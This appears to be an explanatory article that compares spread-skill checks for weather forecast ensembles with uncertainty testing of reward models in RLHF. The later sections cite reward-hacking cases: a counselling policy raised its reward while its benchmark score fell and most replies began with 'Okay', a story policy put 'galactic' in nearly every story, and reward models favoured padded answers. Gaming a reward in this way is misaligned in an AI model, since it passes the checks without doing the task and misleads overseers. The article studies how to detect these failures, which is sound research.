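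Before correction, ECMWF's physical and AI ensembles were both strongly underdispersive, and both had a worse average CRPS than a forecast made from the station's 50 most recent observations. This is probably partly because a forecast for a grid cell 9 or 30 kilometres wide doesn't represent the wind at a single mast. After correction, both were significantly better than that simple forecast up to 11 days ahead. The histograms became much flatter, though some underdispersion remained.

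The method needs enough recent cases. Kocsis and Baran found that 30 days of data gave unstable models for forecasts beyond ten days, both in the four-constant version and in a related approach that fits separate percentiles of the wind speed. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) tested post-processing on temperatures in the western United States and the flow of the Brahmaputra river. It found that post-processing could make the relation between spread and skill as reliable as a perfect ensemble's, but that doing so discarded some of the useful information in how the spread varied.

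### The record of physical ensembles

ECMWF and the US weather service began running ensembles operationally in 1992. In 2005 Roberto Buizza and colleagues compared the ensembles of ECMWF, Canada and the United States and found too little spread in all three.

ECMWF's physical ensemble has since largely closed the gap between spread and error for large-scale weather. Haiden and colleagues report that the two matched very well overall in the winter of 2024–25 for the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure level, about 5.5 kilometres up, in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. But the ensemble had too little spread for its error in temperature at 850 hectopascals, about 1.5 kilometres up, and the shortfall was larger than in previous years.

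The right spread also changes over time. A model upgrade in November 2024 changed how ECMWF represents uncertainty in processes such as cloud formation and turbulence. It reduced excess spread in the storm tracks, but it increased spread near the ground so much that some members produced rather extreme scenarios. ECMWF expected to reduce that increase in a later version. The ensemble's spread in tropical cyclone positions went from slightly too narrow to slightly too wide. Over about 20 years, the share of temperature forecasts near the ground with a CRPS above 5 degrees fell from about 7% to 3%, according to Haiden and colleagues, which reflects better accuracy as well as better spread.

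An ensemble's spread can match its error well aloft and still be far too small at wind stations, because the comparison aloft uses ECMWF's own smoothed estimate of the atmosphere, while a station measures local wind that the model can't resolve. Whether an ensemble has enough spread depends on the quantity it is supposed to predict.

### The record of AI ensembles

The first AI weather ensembles mostly consisted of several models, each trained to minimise its squared error. Lang and colleagues report that these ensembles tended to have too little spread. A model trained this way predicts something close to the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm may pass north or south of a city, each model may forecast a weak, blurred storm covering both paths. The forecasts are then similar even though the real outcome is uncertain. Reward ensembles resemble these early systems, since developers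 usually train each member to give the best single score.

Later systems learn to produce a distribution. ECMWF's AIFS ensemble gives each member its own random noise during the forecast. In training, the high-resolution version produces two forecasts from the same starting state and uses a score close to the fair CRPS, which for two members is

½·|x₁ − y| + ½·|x₂ − y| − ½·|x₁ − x₂|.

The last term improves the score as the members move apart, and the other two worsen it as they move away from the truth. But if x₁ equals y, the exact fair score is zero however far x₂ is from y, so Lang and colleagues mix in 5% of the ordinary CRPS.

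The AIFS ensemble became operational in July 2025. Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, report that its forecasts scored up to 25% better than those of ECMWF's physical ensemble, but that its spread was larger than its error for a range of variables above the surface. They think the likely cause is that both ensembles start from the same perturbed states. ECMWF had chosen the size of those perturbations for the physical model, which makes larger errors. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* gives the example of temperature at 850 hectopascals, which has too much spread between days 2 and 8.

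Spread matches error better near the ground. In June 2026, Haiden reported in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* that the spread of both ensembles' five-day temperature forecasts was a useful predictor of day-to-day changes in error over large areas. The AI ensemble's spread matched its error more closely than the physical ensemble's did. In May, ECMWF had replaced the AIFS ensemble with a second version, trained with a score that compares forecasts at several spatial scales (ECMWF, *Implementation of AIFS ENS v2*, 2026).

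GenCast, Google DeepMind's AI ensemble, starts from random noise and refines it into a forecast. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) compared GenCast with Nvidia's model, also called FourCastNet 3, on weather from 2020. GenCast mostly had too much spread for its error. FourCastNet 3 had a ratio of spread to error near 1, though its spread was somewhat too small for part of the period between one and eight days ahead.

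Other AI ensembles are still far too narrow. *HRRRCast* (2025), a regional model, had an average spread-to-error ratio of 0.6. Its developers used random noise within the model and plan to vary the starting states as well. *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) reports a ratio of about 0.43 for short-range rain forecasts with 16 members and calls such shortfalls common in its field. It suggests a larger ensemble as a possible remedy, but, as with reward ensembles, adding members would not raise the expected spread.

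The ratio can also change within one system. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes an ensemble that estimates the current weather from observations and then forecasts it. For the current weather, its ratios were between 0.43 and 0.68 across six variables. For forecasts one day ahead they were between 0.91 and 1.10, and over the first ten days they averaged 0.92 to 0.97. At day 1, the truth fell outside the ensemble's range in 3.1% to 5.5% of cases, close to the 4% expected from a well-calibrated ensemble of that size. A test on the forecasts alone would have missed the much larger overconfidence about the current weather.

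## Testing a reward model's spread with fresh comparisons

Weather forecasters can test an ensemble's spread every day, because they soon observe the weather they were forecasting. Researchers usually test a reward model's uncertainty on fixed sets of comparisons. These sets rarely include answers from a policy trained on the reward model's scores.

### What current tests measure

*RewardUQ* compares four methods on this kind of data: an ensemble of 20 small networks, an ensemble of eight adapters, dropout, and a Bayesian linear head. The team used language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, though only up to 4 billion for adapters and dropout. They trained on three datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and evaluated all four methods on RewardBench, a public benchmark, where none was consistently best.

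The predictions' calibration error, averaged over bins, was typically below 10 percentage points. The team counted an error in the upper and lower bounds only when a bin's actual win rate fell outside them, and this error was typically below 4 points. If the first answer won 75% of the time in a bin, an average upper bound of 70% would add to the error, but one of 90% would add nothing. A method that always gave bounds of 0% and 100% would therefore have zero error on this measure.

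*RewardUQ* compensates with a ranking that credits confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. A prediction counts as confident if the two answers' reward ranges don't overlap. Gains on this ranking shrank as models got larger, which the team attributes to greater overconfidence. The ranges also depend on the scaling factor c, which was 2 for the small networks and dropout and 0.5 for the linear head. A good result therefore doesn't show that the spread itself is the right size.

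The team left out reinforcement learning so that its other effects would not obscure the quality of the uncertainty estimates. The results therefore provide little evidence about a trained policy's outputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between prediction quality on the training distribution and on the optimised policy's answers. More data from the training distribution will not necessarily close this gap. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the reward that best fits the starting policy's answers is generally not the best fit for later answers. Even with unlimited comparisons and training, the policy may never reach the best one available.

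In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to write a counsellor's replies, using a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. The policy's score on a separate benchmark peaked at 3.69, then fell to 3.37 by the end of training, while its reward kept rising. By then, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay". In a second task, a policy trained to write stories used the word "galactic" in almost all of them, whatever the prompt.

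The researchers then expanded the reward model's 30,000 training samples with about 15,000 pairs that showed the counselling policy's known exploits. Accuracy on the fixed test set rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. A policy trained on the new model exploited it too, mostly in different ways. Test accuracy did not reveal that either reward model could be exploited.

Another test, which needs no labels, is to check whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar material. Sun and colleagues compared uncertainty on ordinary chat with uncertainty on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text. Their own model was more uncertain on the unfamiliar material, but an ensemble of five reward models had much the same spread on everything, including ordinary chat. This test doesn't check whether the spread is large enough, so an ensemble that passes may still have far too little.

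### A spread-skill test for preferences

No one seems to have published a spread-skill test for preferences. The version here is an original illustration based on the forecasters' formula, with invented numbers.

Developers show each pair of answers to k different people and record the share f who prefer the first. The ensemble's N members predict this share with a mean of p̄ and a variance of s². If the ensemble is sound, the true share p is like one more member, and

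average of (f − p̄)² = (N + 1)/N · (average of s²) + (average of p(1 − p)) / k.

The last term is the noise that comes from asking only k people. It corresponds to the error variance of a thermometer.

Suppose five members have a spread of 0.05, ten people judge each pair, and about 60% of all people would prefer the first answer. The squared gap should then average

1.2 × 0.0025 + 0.24/10 = 0.003 + 0.024 = 0.027.

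If the developers observe 0.054, subtracting the noise leaves 0.030, whereas a sound ensemble would have 0.003. The ensemble's variance is then ten times too small, and its spread is about three times too small.

Developers don't know p, but they can estimate the noise from the labels, because f(1 − f)/(k − 1) has the same average as p(1 − p)/k. With 100 pairs and ten labels each, the estimate of 0.030 has a standard error of about 0.008 if the ensemble's errors follow a bell curve, which is small enough to rule out 0.003. Spreading the same 1,000 labels over 500 pairs, two per pair, would raise the standard error to 0.012. Both standard errors assume that the labels are independent. If the same annotators judge many pairs, developers have to treat each annotator as one unit when they calculate the standard error.

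One label per pair can hardly reveal the fault, because the observed share f is then always 0 or 1 and the labels contain no information about their own noise. The earlier ensemble predicted 70% for each of 2,000 pairs, when the true share p was 90% in half of them and 50% in the rest. Its squared error is 0.04 in every pair, and the variance of a single label, p(1 − p), averages 0.17. With one label per pair, the squared gap between f and the prediction therefore averages 0.21, the same as if the true share were 70% everywhere. With ten labels per pair, the gap averages 0.057 instead of the 0.021 expected if the true share were 70% everywhere, which makes the error obvious.

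In the example with a true share of 60%, single labels raise the average, but only from 0.243 to 0.270. An ordinary calibration check could find that fault anyway, because the predictions scatter around a constant share.

The rank histogram provides a second test. Even with a sound ensemble of five, the true value is below the lowest member's score one time in six, so developers who use that score as a cautious estimate should expect it to be too high that often. In the overconfident example, it would be too high about 37% of the time.

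Label noise can push f outside the members' range even when p is inside it. To allow for this, developers can simulate ten labels from each member's predicted probability and rank f among the resulting shares, breaking ties at random. Weather forecasters make the same correction by adding a random instrument error to each member's forecast.

### Which pairs to test

The five reward models that scored answers by how thorough they looked would pass any test limited to answers like those in their training data. When comparing a padded answer with a merely thorough one, they predicted that about 99.97% of people would choose the padded answer, but the correct figure was 50%. Asking ten people to judge one such pair would almost certainly expose the error, because all ten would choose the padded answer only about once in 1,000 times.

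Developers therefore need pairs that include the latest policy's answers, and should report those results separately from results on ordinary answers, since a joint average could hide the difference. Some pairs should contain one answer from the policy and one from the model it started from. Once nearly every story the policy writes contains the word "galactic", comparing two of its stories can't show whether people like the word.

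The signed gap also measures bias. If people choose the policy's answers less often than the ensemble predicts, the reward model is biased in the policy's favour.

Qiao and colleagues made a similar check on reasoning problems, where outcomes are easy to sample repeatedly. They had a language model finish each partial solution 16 times and compared its success rate with the reward model's prediction. When the training labels came from a stronger model than the one being tested, the reward model overestimated success, and did so by more on unfamiliar problems. When the labels came from the same model that was tested, the errors on familiar problems centred on zero but still varied. Some of that variation is noise, since a success rate measured over 16 attempts has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points when the true chance is 50%. They checked the errors of a single reward model and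 didn't compare them with an ensemble's spread.

### Temperature scaling

The usual repair for overconfident predictions is temperature scaling. Developers divide every difference in score by a constant T, chosen to make the predicted probabilities fit held-out labels as well as possible. A difference of 3 means a probability of 95% without scaling, but 75% with T = 2.7.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that the best temperatures for language models that moderate content ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. Using them cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing the order of the cases by confidence.

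Dividing a reward model's scores by a temperature T above 1 doesn't change their order, which is a serious limitation. Best-of-n selection still picks the same answer. In reinforcement learning, dividing the reward by T has the same effect as multiplying the KL penalty's weight β by T, which restrains good and bad changes alike. Dividing each ensemble member's scores by T makes the predictions less confident, but it also divides the spread by T, shrinking the disagreement that should indicate errors in the reward.

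A single constant also can't correct overconfidence on some data and underconfidence on other data. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) fits an extra temperature for each type of question, but notes that this still fails if the model is overconfident on one source of data and underconfident on another of the same type. Isotonic regression, which *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes for models that score partial solutions, is more flexible because it replaces the constant with a step function that never decreases. It can correct a distortion of almost any shape as long as the scores are in the right order.

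Another method, Platt scaling, turns a single score r into the probability that an answer is good, σ(a·r + b), by fitting a and b to answers of known quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that the same score can mean different things for a coding question and a creative prompt. The fit also becomes invalid during reinforcement learning, because the distribution of scores shifts as the policy changes.

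### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from errors on held-out cases. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a reward model that predicts quantiles of an answer's rating. The quantiles divide the rating scale into slices of equal probability. For each held-out answer, the researchers find the narrowest block of one slice, then of two neighbouring slices, and so on, and record how many slices the block has when it first includes the actual rating.

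Suppose there are 99 held-out answers and the target is 90% coverage. The researchers take the 90th smallest count and use that many slices for every new answer. If the new answer is exchangeable with the held-out ones, its count is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the interval contains its rating with at least 90% probability. This holds even if the reward model is badly wrong, which is an advantage over a posterior computed on the assumption that its model is correct.

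The method's weak point is its assumption that the held-out answers are exchangeable with the answers scored later. Pan and colleagues draw the held-out answers from the training distribution, but a trained policy writes different ones. They acknowledge that a severe distribution shift during training may make the intervals unreliable.

Researchers kept the half of the test answers with the lowest uncertainty and measured how much of the variation in ratings the reward model explained.

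| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half, no uncertainty | 36% | 56% | 85% |
| Deep ensemble | 40% | 63% | 88% |
| Best rival method | 53% | 77% | 96% |
| Pan and colleagues | 54% | 79% | 99% |

The method is good at picking out answers whose ratings it can predict, but this comparison doesn't measure how often the intervals contained the rating. Pan and colleagues also propose giving uncertain answers less weight in policy training. Their abstract reports less reward hacking, but all the experiments they present are offline, and they leave broader tests of policy training to future work.

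Prediction intervals also work better for ratings than for comparisons. A comparison has only two outcomes, so if 60% of people pick the first answer, an interval with 90% coverage has to include both outcomes. Even with ratings, a wide interval may reflect disagreement among raters rather than uncertainty in the reward model's estimate.

### Stronger judges and new labels

Developers can also leave the uncertainty estimates as they are and use them to decide which pairs to send to a more accurate judge. Xu and colleagues, who used a slower language model as the judge, also tested this on RM-Bench, a benchmark designed to mislead reward models with differences in style. Their reward model alone was right on 68.0% of pairs. Accuracy rose to 76.6% when they sent the judge the most uncertain 27% of pairs, and to 73.5% when they sent a random 27%. The judge alone reached 88.1%.

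The results on the hardest pairs also give a rough measure of overconfidence. When 44% of all pairs were sent to the judge because of high uncertainty, accuracy on the hard pairs was 65.3%, compared with 78.9% for the judge alone. Both methods use the judge's verdict on the pairs sent to it, so the difference comes from pairs the reward model decided by itself. On at least roughly one in seven hard pairs, the reward model was wrong and the judge was right, but the uncertainty was too low for the pair to be sent to the judge. Having people label a random share of the low-uncertainty pairs would find such cases and supply data for the spread-skill test.

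Collecting new human labels during training directly addresses the shift in the policy's answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early system that retrained its reward model 19 times over two million training episodes. The system collected labels faster at the start, so by the halfway point it had three quarters of the labels planned for the training period. Collecting labels during training was important for summarising text but not for simpler style tasks.

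The same developers gathered validation samples at a constant rate, each with two answers from the starting model and two from the current policy. They used these to measure progress and could then add them to the training data. Such samples would suit a spread-skill test if developers ran it before training on them and collected enough labels for each pair.

It is difficult to decide how often to relabel. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that relabelling too often wastes information in the labels, while relabelling too rarely lets the policy reach areas where the reward model is unreliable. Errors also become hard to correct once the policy stops producing varied answers.

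Some methods aim to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes by updating it from the policy's own behaviour. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts it to the latest answers during training, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) uses the policy's internal activity. Checking whether the predictions match people's preferences about the new answers still requires new human judgements.

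Baldo and colleagues use a language model to look for exploits as they appear. Every five training steps, it reads 32 of the policy's answers and can propose a penalty for a pattern that the reward model seems to favour. A second model then checks every answer for the penalised patterns. The counselling policy scored 3.80 instead of 3.37 on its benchmark, and the story-writing policy scored 60.5 instead of 54.8. The model that proposed the penalties also judged the counselling benchmark, but the advantage was similar with a different judge, at 4.06 against 3.54. The method can catch a pattern only after it has appeared in several answers.

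### Where labels differ from weather observations

Forecasters can test an ensemble against thermometers, which measure the quantity they want to know, but a reward model's test labels only record what people picked. Suppose 70% of annotators choose a confident false claim because they don't check it, and the ensemble predicts 70% with a spread of 0.05. The ensemble passes the spread-skill test. But if only 20% of people with a fact-checking tool would choose the claim, the ensemble's error measured against their choices is 0.5, ten times its spread. Forecasters have the same problem if every thermometer reads too high, but they can calibrate a thermometer against a physical standard.

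For most open-ended tasks there is no such standard. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly about language models' answers, even when using the same criteria. Developers who rely on a substitute measure will mistake its errors for errors that the whole ensemble shares, as Afrin and Shihab showed. If the shared error has a variance of 0.5 and the measure's own error has a variance of 1, developers will estimate the variance of the shared error as 1.5.

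Afrin and Shihab propose using two measures. Developers calculate the ensemble's error against each one and take the covariance of the two results. This gives the correct 0.5 if the measures' errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. If the measures' errors have a covariance of 0.4, the result is 0.9. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend measures that work in different ways, such as a program that checks answers and a separate judge. Two groups of annotators who both don't check the facts would not have independent errors.

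The second difference is that a reward model's weaknesses change the policy, whereas the weather is unaffected by flaws in a forecast. Forecasters can therefore reasonably expect an ensemble that had the right spread last winter to be about right this winter. A reward model's good result on the policy's current answers is weaker evidence about its answers a thousand steps later. For example, new exploits appeared after Baldo and colleagues' retraining.

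Labels also take time to collect. Each of Baldo and colleagues' training runs used 200 steps of 512 answers, or about 102,000 answers. A test with 1,000 labels, ten for each of 100 pairs, would cover at most 0.2% of those answers, and the policy would keep changing while people labeled the pairs. Developers could pause training for each test or accept results that describe an earlier policy.

Automatic signals can help developers decide when a test is worth paying for. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores, disagreement among verifiers, and answers with an unusually high reward but weak support from independent checks. A sudden change in any of these would be a reason to buy labels early. An error that all the models share may not change any of these signals, so developers would also need to run some tests on a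 fixed schedule.
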